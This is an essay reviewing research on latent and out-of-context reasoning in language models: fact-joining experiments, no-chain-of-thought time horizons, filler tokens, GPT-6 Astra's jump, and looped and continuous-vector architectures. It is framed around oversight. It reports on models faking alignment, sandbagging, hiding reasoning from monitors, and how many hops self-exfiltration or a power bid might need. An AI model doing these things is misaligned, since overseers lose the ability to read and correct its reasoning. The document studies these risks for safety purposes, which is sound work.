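In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) described seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answered in German. They finetuned models on these descriptions, meaning they trained finished models a little further, but included no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then asked each model how Pangolin would reply to an ordinary English question and counted any answer in German as correct.

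This failed at first. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored at most 6% across the seven chatbots, compared with 2% before, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When they used 300 paraphrases of each description instead, the score rose to 17%.

Accuracy also rose with size in both GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-1 family. Even the smallest models could learn to recite the descriptions, but larger ones were better at acting on them. Part of this gain is unrelated to training data, because small models also did worse when the description was in the prompt.

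In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to connect the company to Pangolin and Pangolin to German. The best score, 9%, came from a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters rather than the far larger GPT-3, so size was not all that mattered. All of these models are very weak by today's standards.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tests the opposite inference, from behaviour back to its source. GPT-4o learned facts about fictitious chatbots and could then infer which of them had produced example outputs in its training data. This worked for only some behaviours, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability.

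### Working out a function from its outputs

Chatbot descriptions state the fact that the model has to use, but in *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained models only on the consequences of a fact. In one task, they finetuned GPT-3.5 on short pieces of Python code that applied a function with a meaningless name to a number, which might turn 19 into 6. The training data covered 19 simple functions and never defined any of them.

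Afterwards, the model could write correct definitions for most of the simple functions, such as "divide by three and round down". It could also work out an input from an output, although every example went the other way. It struggled with functions that multiply a number and then add another.

The model was also poor at combining what it had learned. The researchers gave it practice at composing eight of the functions, which means applying one to the result of another, and then tested it on the rest, where it beat the baseline by only 6%. It did better at adding or subtracting two functions, beating the baseline by 20%.

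In another task, the model learned the distances between a place called "City 50337" and hundreds of known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. Together, the distances implied that it was Paris. Across five such hidden cities, GPT-3.5 named the right one 56% of the time. When asked to choose a local food from five options, four of them from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for a random guess.

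A task with biased coins shows how many documents a model can draw on. Each training document reported a single flip. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. GPT-3.5 was poor at stating the bias, and preferred 80% whichever coin it was trained on. But models trained on the 80% coin preferred that answer more strongly, and the researchers could use this difference to classify 22 of 24 models correctly.

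The models probably reached these conclusions during training, not when asked the question. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and allowed no written steps, GPT-3.5 did worse on all five tasks than it did after training. The prompt held far fewer examples than the training data, but going from 10 examples to 200 made little difference.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. On three of them, it was no better at predicting data like its training examples, so it hadn't simply learned the examples more accurately. However, it was no better at stating a coin's bias. The two models may also differ in architecture and in how OpenAI finetunes them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

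### Joining two facts

Suppose a model learns from one document that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a town called Showing. "Where was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question because the model has to recall that Russ's spouse is Hay, and then recall where she was born.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models hundreds of invented facts of this kind, each in 30 phrasings. The models, which included Llama 3 8B and the much larger GPT-4o, could recall the individual facts, and most answered well when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, all four did no better than chance.

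One possible reason is that a transformer can only use facts in the order of its layers. If Hay's birthplace is stored in layer 10 and Russ's marriage in layer 20, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly across layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy should have been around 50%. The researchers also forced Llama 3 to store the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in its upper ones, and it still failed.

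The result changed when one of the facts was real. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, had Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked who created that language. The model could answer only by combining the new fact with something it had learned in pretraining. Over 17 sets of such facts, it was right about 20% of the time without written steps. It knew over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, so perfect joining would have given roughly

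0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 64%

It therefore made the connection in about a third of the cases where it could have done.

Llama 3 also had some success when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of a two-step process, because the model may have learned to associate Russ directly with Showing. The same doubt applies to questions about famous people, since a web page that mentions a singer's wife may well say where she was born.

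### What models do with facts from pretraining

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Evans calls more recent blog posts by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt a notable update to the work on multi-hop reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) also tested newer models, with questions built from real facts in Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. It used only chains in which the model knew every fact, and excluded those where Wikidata directly linked entities meant to be several steps apart.

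Three large open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory, without written steps. This is far better than chance-level performance on invented facts, but no model got more than 12% right on questions with four or more hops.

The drop is steeper than one would expect if each connection succeeded or failed independently. A two-hop question needs one connection and a four-hop question needs three, so even the best model's score should have fallen only to about

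0.64³ ≈ 26%

When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, all three models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop ones. They can therefore do several steps in one pass, but this is much harder when they have to recall the facts from their weights.

Small models have trouble drawing conclusions even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Their prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for one of those other people's birth years. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers were right about half the time, and lost most of their advantage over guessing when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

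The large open models' perfect two-hop scores suggest that scale helps a great deal with combining facts, though these models were also trained differently. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) found that larger models tended to be better at two-hop questions about facts stored in their weights, but the gain depended heavily on what kind of thing linked the facts. A larger model might do much better when the link is a country but hardly any better when it is a year.

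### Why some facts join and others don't

Pretraining shows a model the same fact in many settings, often as part of a longer argument. A finetuned fact usually appears alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested how much this matters by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some of them, the practised facts, also appeared in two-hop training questions. It learned in three stages:

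1. It memorised the two-hop questions in its training data.
2. It began to answer new questions that joined two practised facts, and eventually got all of them right.
3. Later still, it began to answer questions that started from an unpractised fact and ended with a practised one.

It never learned to answer questions that ended with an unpractised fact, however long the researchers trained it.

The researchers traced this to the upper layers. By layer 5, the model had usually identified the link between the two facts. When the model saw a fact on its own, it had found the answer by that layer, so the layers above only had to turn the answer into a word. In a two-hop question, those layers also had to look up something about the link, which they had learned to do only for practised facts.

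This fits the results for Llama 3 well. When both facts are invented, the model has not practised using the second one, and it fails. It sometimes succeeds when the second fact is a real one about Scala, which it probably practised using during pretraining.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found a problem with the opening fact too. Suppose finetuning teaches a model that Lena Hart has become a Japanese citizen. The model can state this fact, but when asked who the head of state of her country is, it often names the head of state of her old country. Shi found that the model's internal vector at the end of the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" hardly resembled the vector for Japan. Finetuning had taught the model to produce "Japan" near the top of the stack, after the layers that look up heads of state.

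When Shi replaced that vector with the one the original model produces on reading "Japan", accuracy rose from below 30% to between 35% and 55%, depending on the model. Shi then added a term to the training objective that has much the same effect permanently. It penalises the distance

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

where *h* is the model's vector for "Lena Hart's country" and *e* is its original vector for Japan.

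After finetuning, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters normally answered about 30% of these questions correctly. With the new term, they answered 62–71%, compared with 51–54% on the same chains before the edit, when they used their original knowledge. The models had gained no layers and seen no two-hop examples, so a developer could greatly increase this kind of unwritten reasoning without scaling up or changing the architecture. This would be especially useful for continual learning.

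Zhang and colleagues looped their model by making its top four layers share weights with the bottom four, which amounts to running four layers twice. The weights that looked up facts at the start of a question could then do so again for the link, and the model learned to answer every type of question. The looped model was no deeper than the original, so looping would not affect whether it met a limit on opaque serial depth.

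### Whether to call it reasoning

Some of these results may come from learned associations, without the model deducing anything. GPT-3.5 could already add 14 to a number before finetuning. Each training example may have slightly strengthened the connection between a meaningless function name and that operation, until the name alone was enough to trigger it. If so, the model could define or invert the function because it already knew how to do this for "add 14".

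Treutlein and colleagues ran one task that somewhat weakens this explanation. They trained models on outputs from two functions without naming either one. The models did better than the baseline at picking out which two functions they had learned, though they were still often wrong. But a model could have connected the functions to the prompt's format instead of a name.

Association can also lead a model to false conclusions. Suppose everyone in its training data who lives in Paris speaks French and, by coincidence, keeps bees. If the model then learns that someone new lives in Paris, it may conclude that she speaks French and keeps bees. If the same process produces both conclusions, a model that draws more conclusions from its training data won't necessarily draw more true ones.

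The experiment with Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is harder to dismiss, because no document connected this invented person to the creator of Scala, so the model had to link the two through Scala. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with Dallas and Austin also found an intermediate step inside a model, along with a shortcut that skipped it.

Whether a model reached a conclusion by deduction or association may matter little to an overseer, since neither leaves any text to read. Whether the model can build on the conclusion matters more, and this was Nesov's worry about continual learning. GPT-3.5's weak results on composing functions suggest that it could barely begin to do this. A current model might do much better, particularly if its developer trained it to make new facts usable.

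### What grows with scale

These experiments are strong evidence that scaling affects out-of-context reasoning. Larger models were better at acting on descriptions, inferring hidden facts and combining facts from pretraining. The main exception was combining two invented facts, where GPT-4o failed as completely as much smaller models. Few of the comparisons vary size alone, so better data and training may account for some of the improvement.

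The number of facts a model can join seems to grow much more slowly than the range of facts it can use. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small transformers on questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers they needed grew in proportion to the number of hops *k*, but the amount of training data grew exponentially:

data ≈ c × mᵏ

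Here *c* is a constant and *m* is the factor by which each extra hop multiplies the data needed. For illustration, if *m* were 10, a hundred times as much data would add only two hops. Starting with easier questions reduced the data needed but did not remove the problem. This agrees with the steep drop that Detkov and colleagues found in much larger models.

A model that can do more without written steps won't necessarily write less. Nearly all of these experiments forbade written steps, so they don't show how often a model would skip them if it were free to use them. OpenAI's study of its o3 and GPT-5.1 training runs gives some reason to expect a connection between being able to do without the steps and writing less, since the chain of thought got shorter on some tasks that needed less reasoning.

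Reinforcement learning can also make a model act on an out-of-context fact, even if the model is small. Berglund and colleagues asked a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters that had learned about Pangolin to write film reviews as Pangolin. They rewarded positive reviews, but gave about ten times as much reward for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. After 500 training steps, the model wrote in German 88% of the time. A model that had not been trained on the descriptions of Pangolin never discovered the larger reward.

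Without the description of Pangolin, the model would have been very unlikely to try answering in German. Once rewarded for doing so, it tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so it was no longer relying on the description. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites later studies in which leading models used out-of-context reasoning to behave unsafely, for example by pretending to share their developer's aims.

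Questions about spouses and birthplaces may reveal little about how well a model could hide harmful reasoning. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model planning to exploit a flawed test might have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, where they are much easier to combine. They suggest giving models harmful tasks while a monitor reads what they write, to test directly whether the models can keep incriminating reasoning out of the text.

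## What models can solve without writing anything down

Balesni and colleagues pointed out that a model planning to exploit a flawed test may need only facts already in its prompt. Researchers test how far a model can get with such facts by giving it a problem, forbidding it to write any steps, and checking its immediate answer.

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, Greenblatt (2025) tested models on 907 problems from school mathematics competitions without letting them write any steps. The prompt stated each problem five times, which helps. One problem asks how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle can go with any of seven others, the next free one with any of five, and the next with any of three, which gives 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Claude Opus 4.5 got this right, but it failed to count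 the three-digit palindromes (numbers such as 363) that are multiples of 11, though there are only eight. Both problems would take a strong student an estimated three to four minutes, and the model solved about half of the problems in that range.

### From right answers to minutes

A model's no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time without writing any reasoning. The calculation follows a method from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, which used it for models that were free to write out their reasoning:

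1. Researchers collect questions of very different lengths and find or estimate how long each would take a person.
2. They make the model answer at once and correct its scores for lucky guesses.
3. They fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a question of any length.
4. They read off the length at which the curve passes 50%.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵃ)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *a* sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. If *h* is 3 minutes and *a* is 0.5, the model answers two-thirds of 45-second questions correctly and one-third of 12-minute questions.

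Ward, Gould, Woodruff and many co-authors, including Greenblatt, applied this to 14 models in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. They used 43 benchmarks, or sets of test questions, on subjects including mathematics, coding, general knowledge and hiding messages in text. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. At the slow end of the interval, it would still reach almost 10 minutes by 2030.

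When models can write out their reasoning, METR estimates that their time horizon on software tasks doubles about every 182 days. Horizons with and without written reasoning grew at similar rates until GPT-4 and then diverged. Ward and colleagues attribute the split to written reasoning, which has supplied most of the gains since. This favors readability, because models improved faster at the kind of reasoning people can read, though their unwritten reasoning also improved.

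The no-CoT horizon also grew much faster than the number of serial steps a transformer can do in one pass. The horizon doubled every year, while Sheffield and colleagues project that ordinary scaling doubles the number of steps only every three to four years. If both figures are roughly right, most of the horizon's growth came from models doing more with each layer, and a limit on serial depth would have done little to slow it.

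### How far to trust the minutes

Language models estimated many of the human times. Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a student good enough to qualify for the AIME, a difficult American competition. Ward and colleagues used existing measurements for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of real human times and had it estimate the missing ones.

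Errors in the time estimates affect the length of the horizons more than the trend. If every estimate were twice the true time, every horizon would be twice too long, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be wrong only if the estimates were worse for long questions than for short ones, or the reverse. Ward and colleagues found roughly the same doubling time when they kept only the questions with measured times.

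They also measured difficulty without using human times. They had o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, attempt each question eight times, and took the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. Without writing anything down, GPT-5.5 can solve questions that take o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this figure doubles every 437 days. The agreement with the results based on human times is reassuring, though token counts also depend on how o3-mini reasons, and questions it never solved had to be left out.

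The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's 3-minute estimate runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. It is this wide because models do well on some benchmarks and badly on others of the same length, so the result depends on which ones the researchers happened to include.

Human time may also be the wrong unit for some tasks. In one benchmark, the model has to spot sabotage in a record of another AI's actions. A person reads the record line by line, while a transformer processes all of it in parallel. A record that takes a person an hour to read may therefore take the model very few sequential steps, so a high score wouldn't show that the model can plan for an hour.

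Memory could also inflate the results. Greenblatt rejected several well-known problem sets because Opus 4.5 immediately solved 80–90% of the problems and did no worse on the hard ones, which suggests it had seen the answers. On the set he kept, its success rate fell smoothly as the problems got harder. Ward and colleagues admit that some of their benchmarks test factual recall.

Other errors lower the estimate. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately in training, so they may do it poorly, and a better prompt could improve their results. Ward and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a lower limit on what models could solve without writing out their reasoning. They don't claim that models hide reasoning in practice, and some models write out their steps even when they don't need to.

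### More room without more layers

A model often does better if the prompt contains meaningless text, called filler tokens, between the problem and the answer. When Greenblatt inserted the numbers from 1 to 300, Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems rose from 45% to 51%. Strings of dots and mock Latin worked about as well, and so did stating the problem five times. On generated arithmetic problems, stating each one ten times raised the score from 46% to 60%.

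A comment on Redwood Research's blog explains how filler can help a model solve a problem. The filler comes after the problem, so the model can use its vectors at those positions for partial calculations. The pass that produces the answer then reads the results through attention. Filler before the problem would be useless, because no position in a transformer can read a later one.

On the grid of layers and positions, filler adds columns but no rows. One of Greenblatt's arithmetic problems shows the difference:

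(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The sign // means dividing and rounding down. The longest chain has five steps, which give −805, −27, 1,836, −1,901 and 2,034. The first bracket, 133, can be computed separately and is needed only in the last step. A model with more positions could compute that bracket at another position, or repeat the same multiplication at several positions to reduce errors, but the chain of five steps would still have to fit into its layers.

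Greenblatt found a measurable benefit in Claude 3 Opus, so the ability had existed for well over a year before anyone noticed it. On the arithmetic problems, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gained nothing. Gemini 3 Pro scored 15 percentage points higher on them when the prompt repeated the problem, but 21 points lower with filler. In models that can use repeats, the benefit on competition problems is about 0.4 doublings, which makes the horizon 1.3 times as long and equals roughly five months of the trend.

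Arithmetic may be the only thing that filler helps with. Greenblatt couldn't rule this out, because even his word problems involve a lot of calculation. Later tests on GPT-6 Astra gave mixed results. Counting to 500 raised its score by about 12 points on competition mathematics and about 4 points on difficult science questions, but ten filler tokens lowered its score on a test of strategic scheming by 14 points.

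In these experiments the researchers supplied the filler, but text that the model writes itself also adds positions. A model that restated a question before answering could use the added positions to work on the answer, and an overseer would see only the restatement. The gain would be modest, and nobody in these studies observed a model doing this on purpose.

### Astra and the forecast

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to have passed the 7-minute horizon forecast for 2028, more than a year early. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make the figure too high.

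*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a later paper by some of the researchers behind the June forecast, tests Astra on 37 of their own benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. This makes the calculation unreliable, because a curve can only show where a model starts to fail if the questions are hard enough to make it fail.

On the short-answer questions, the best fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with *a* at only 0.276. On that curve, Astra would immediately answer about a quarter of the questions that take a person 100 hours, which is implausible. To correct this, the researchers added ten invented benchmarks with questions that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get all of these questions wrong. The best-fit horizon then fell to about 19 minutes.

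The answer depends heavily on how many such benchmarks they invent:

| Invented benchmarks, all scored at zero | Median estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| One, at 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 11 minutes to 219 hours |
| Three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Ten, starting at 2 hours | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
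| Twenty, starting at 1 hour | 13 minutes | 6 to 28 minutes |

A commenter asked what evidence there was for the zeros. The reply was that Astra does badly on some much shorter puzzles, such as sudoku, and would surely fail longer ones of the same kind. That is a good reason to expect some failures on long tasks, but not failure on every question over two hours. The lower end of the range has better support. When the researchers repeated the estimate without any invented data and dropped the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied, they got 9.2 minutes, which they think is probably too low. They believe the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and most likely between 15 and 40 minutes.

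An increase from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 minutes is 2.3 to 3.7 doublings. At the old rate, that would have taken about two and a half to four years, but it happened within months. GPT-5.5's interval is so wide that the two models' ranges overlap, so the stronger evidence for a real jump is how they did on the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles, first version | 28% | 92% |
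| ARC puzzles, second version | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Greenblatt's competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and was better by 19.5 points on average. But the researchers gave Astra a different instruction from the one they gave other models. It told Astra to give its final answer as the first token, and they found that it helped. Some of the gap may come from that instruction, though it's hard to believe that wording alone accounts for a rise from 1% to 55%.

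A single horizon also doesn't show how much Astra's performance varies between tasks. On the 16 benchmarks where the researchers could calculate a separate figure, the horizon ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage from a record of actions. The median was only a few minutes, partly because Astra's easiest benchmarks had to be left out. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. At 80% success, it is about a minute and a half, even with the ten invented benchmarks included.

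### Where a chain of questions breaks

Rohan Subramani first suspected that Astra had trained on the test problems, so he wrote 24 prompts of his own to check. He ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's software reported zero reasoning tokens every time. He left the answers out of his post so that future models wouldn't learn them.

One prompt asks for the best-known physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain in sake. The model has to identify the grain, take its first three letters, and match them to a physicist. Astra was right every time and Sol never was. Subramani then replaced "sake" with "the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white". Astra was still right every time, and Sol was right once in 20 attempts.

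Another set of prompts shows the limit of Astra's ability more clearly. In the simplest version, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani then made the city harder to identify, one step at a time.

| How the prompt identifies Belgrade | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
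| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| With the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| With Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Adding the last step, recalling where Einstein was born, cut Astra's score from 62% to 20%. Astra can surely name Einstein's birthplace, so the problem seems to be the number of steps rather than missing knowledge. The scores come from repeated attempts at one question, with only 20 attempts in the last row, so another chain of the same length might break earlier or later. Neither model ever solved a short cipher that came with one worked example.

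Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one needs a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two or three, though he says his labels may be off by one. He also thinks that a person who knew the facts could take less than two minutes to answer any of the non-puzzle questions Astra gets wrong. That is hard to reconcile with a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, unless the horizon mostly reflects problems that supply their own facts. Detkov and colleagues found the same contrast in open models, which could combine several facts from the prompt but few from memory.

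For safety, the number of steps may matter more than the number of minutes. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, takes zero to three hops, that hiding it from determined testers would take more, and that a model would need a great many to copy itself out of a company's control. Ward and colleagues made similar estimates, but measured them in minutes. They thought 3 minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to obey an instruction or to judge whether it is being tested, but probably not to plan a long bid for power. They expected 25 minutes to allow much more subversion.

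A commenter on the Astra estimate worries that a model could repeat such short bursts of reasoning any number of times during a long task. A standard transformer has to write a conclusion down before it can start a long new calculation from it, so forty separate half-minute thoughts don't add up to one twenty-minute thought. Each of those short thoughts could still lead to a bad decision.

### Scale, training or design

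Models' capacity for unwritten reasoning was growing before anyone reported looped layers in a leading model. The yearly doubling runs from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, a period when developers mostly made models larger and trained them better. So even without a new architecture, scaling would increase how much hidden reasoning models can do, contrary to what some people expect.

Astra's jump is harder to explain. Contamination might explain part of the institute's result on mathematics, but it can't easily explain success on questions that Subramani had just invented. OpenAI says better pretraining made the model more intelligent. Subramani finds this unsatisfying, because a more intelligent model would still need some mechanism for looking up more facts in a row. He leans towards looping, where the model runs through the same layers again. The second run gives it another chance to retrieve a fact,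 as it did in Zhang and colleagues' small transformer, and a vector can carry back far more information than a token.

But other mechanisms besides looping are possible. Shi made ordinary transformers much better at chained questions just by changing how they stored new facts. A much better pretraining run might have a similar effect across everything a model knows. Sol and Astra probably differ in size, data and training as well as in design, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that changes only one of these at a time.

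## Whether latent-reasoning designs work at scale

Other researchers have published similar comparisons, but on much smaller models than Astra. Some of their designs run the same layers repeatedly on one token. Others pass a vector to the next token, in place of a word or alongside it, and one revises a whole block of text at once. A design can beat an ordinary transformer with the same number of weights and still be a poor use of computing power, because the developer could have put the extra computation toward a larger transformer or more data. The most useful comparisons therefore give both models the same computing power, but few studies do this.

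### Thinking longer about one token

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters but only eight separate layers. It handles each token in four steps:

1. Two opening layers turn the text into vectors, *e*.
2. The model sets up a second group of vectors, the state, and fills it with random numbers.
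3. Four middle layers combine *e* with the state to produce a new state, and repeat this as often as the operator chooses.
4. Two closing layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token.

If *R* stands for the four middle layers, each pass computes

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1))

With 32 passes, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The number of passes varied randomly during training, with an average of 32, so that the model would learn to work with many different numbers of passes.

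The model took three attempts to train. In the first, its vectors became the same at every position in the text. In the second, it learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, so it predicted text no better with 32 passes than with one. The third attempt worked, and the researchers trained that model on about 800 billion tokens.

The finished model solved none of the problems in GSM8K, a standard test of school maths, with a single pass through its looped layers, and 35% with 32 passes. It also wrote out its steps on this test, so the loops added to its written reasoning instead of replacing it. A model with the same eight layers, trained without looping on 180 billion tokens, solved 1.8% of the problems. At the same point in its training, the looped model solved 9%.

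The two models had the same number of weights and trained on the same amount of text, but the looped one used far more computing power. Geiping and colleagues put its training compute per token close to that of an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so Huginn's comes to 32 × 0.8 ≈ 26, in billions of parameters times trillions of tokens. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, comes to 28, and it solved 62% of the same problems. An older OLMo model comes to 19 and solved 29%. Huginn's results are therefore no evidence that looping is better. This rough comparison can't show that looping is worse either, because the models trained on different data and OLMo 2's was more carefully chosen.

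The loops seem to help most when the prompt gives the model plenty of information. On a set of difficult science questions, when the prompt contained only the question, extra passes stopped helping after 8 to 12. With 25 to 50 worked examples in the prompt, they kept helping up to about 32. On another science test, giving Huginn a relevant fact raised its score from 38% to 49%, most of the way to OLMo 2's 53%. The researchers suggest that a model with few weights can't memorise many facts but can reason well about facts it receives.

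### Loops against parameters

A developer with *N* times the computing power usually does better to train a model with *N* times the parameters than to loop *N* times. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to beat this rule in *Loop the Loopies!*. They point out that Ouro, which has versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times, did well against larger ordinary models, but that a fair comparison for the bigger version would be a model with about 2.6 × 4 = 10.4 billion parameters. The same multiplication gives 112 billion for Huginn, which is too high because fewer than half of Huginn's weights are in the looped layers and the training signal goes back through only the last eight passes. Geiping and colleagues' figure of 32 billion is more plausible.

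Gao and colleagues' own model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters and uses about 2 billion of them for each token. They arrived at its design as follows:

1. They started from an ordinary mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters and 48 layers.
2. They kept 24 layers and ran each one twice before moving on to the next. The amount of arithmetic stayed about the same, but the chips had to store only half as much intermediate data during training.
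3. They used the spare memory to process twice as many passages at a time, which made training faster.
4. They enlarged the looped model until each training step took as long as it did for the ordinary one.

They then trained both models on 800 billion tokens. Loopie overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead on the average of eight tests of knowledge and common sense. Smaller looped models also beat ordinary ones at four sizes, up to a billion parameters.

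This is the best evidence that looping can be worth the extra arithmetic, but the two models were matched only on training time. Loopie does about 42% more arithmetic per token and makes up for it by using the chips more efficiently. A commenter under *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* concludes that the benefit is mainly better use of memory, and has seen nobody claim that a looped model is much more capable than an equivalent one with separate layers.

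Gao and colleagues also tried more loops, and found that the benefit of each extra pass shrank quickly after the second. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B likewise decided that a third pass wasn't worth its cost. The number of passes and the resulting depth vary a lot between models:

| Model | Parameters | Passes per token | Layers each token goes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training | 132 |
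| Ouro, larger version | 2.6 billion | 4 | 192 |
| Loopie | 20 billion | 2 | 54 |
| Loopie's ordinary opponent | 30 billion | 1 | 48 |

The forum post's literature review, which a language model wrote, gives the same loop counts and says they have fallen as models have grown. The table supports this only weakly, because Ouro is smaller than Huginn and uses far fewer loops. The counts may have fallen because developers began to care more about computing costs. Loopie's two passes came from a search for the best use of training time, while the 32 passes show how many a model can learn to use.

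Extra loops also make a finished model more expensive to run. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that each pass delays the next token and normally needs its own memory for the vectors attention uses from earlier tokens. Geiping and colleagues reduced the memory use by letting later passes overwrite the vectors stored by earlier ones, which didn't lower the model's score on a conversation test. But sharing memory this way can create the hidden path between tokens described earlier.

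Looped models may go beyond two loops. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions Inkling 2 Mini, a model from the company Thinking Machines that runs its middle layers three times. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) proposes a method for training mixtures of experts with more loops, and tests it on models with up to about 1.7 billion parameters. For now, Loopie, the looped design with the strongest evidence at equal compute, is also one of the least worrying for overseers, because its hidden chain is only an eighth longer than that of the model it was compared with.

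### Carrying a thought to the next token

A looped model discards its final vector after its last pass and starts the next token at the first layer. A model that makes two passes through 100 layers can therefore take only 200 hidden steps in sequence, regardless of the answer's length. A 100-layer model that feeds its final vector into the next token can take 100,000 hidden steps in sequence over 1,000 tokens.

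An operator can sometimes switch a model from one arrangement to the other. Huginn normally starts each token from a random state. Geiping and colleagues found that, without further training, it could start from the previous token's final state instead. It then needed one or two fewer passes to settle on a prediction. The saving is small, but carrying the state over removes the fixed limit on hidden depth.

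COCONUT, the experimental design from Meta, removes the words as well. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, trained GPT-2 to reason this way in stages:

1. The model learns from questions with all the reasoning written out.
2. The researchers replace the first written step with one or two vectors, which the model produces and reads back itself, and train it to write the remaining steps.
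3. They replace the second step, then the third, until the model goes from the question to the answer using only vectors.

One of their tests, ProsQA, consists of puzzles about how invented categories, with names like "yumpus" and "rempus", are related, with many branches that lead nowhere. To inspect the model's reasoning, the researchers interrupted it and made it continue in words. In one puzzle, the most likely next category after the first vector was "lempus", with a probability of 33%. After the second vector, it was "rorpus", on a different branch, with 87%. A model reasoning in words might have written "lempus" and then had trouble switching to the other branch.

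The control experiments change how one should read the results:

| Training method | School maths (GSM8K) | Branching logic (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| COCONUT's vectors | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with meaningless pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, with neither | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Answers only, no steps or stages | 16.5% | 76.7% |

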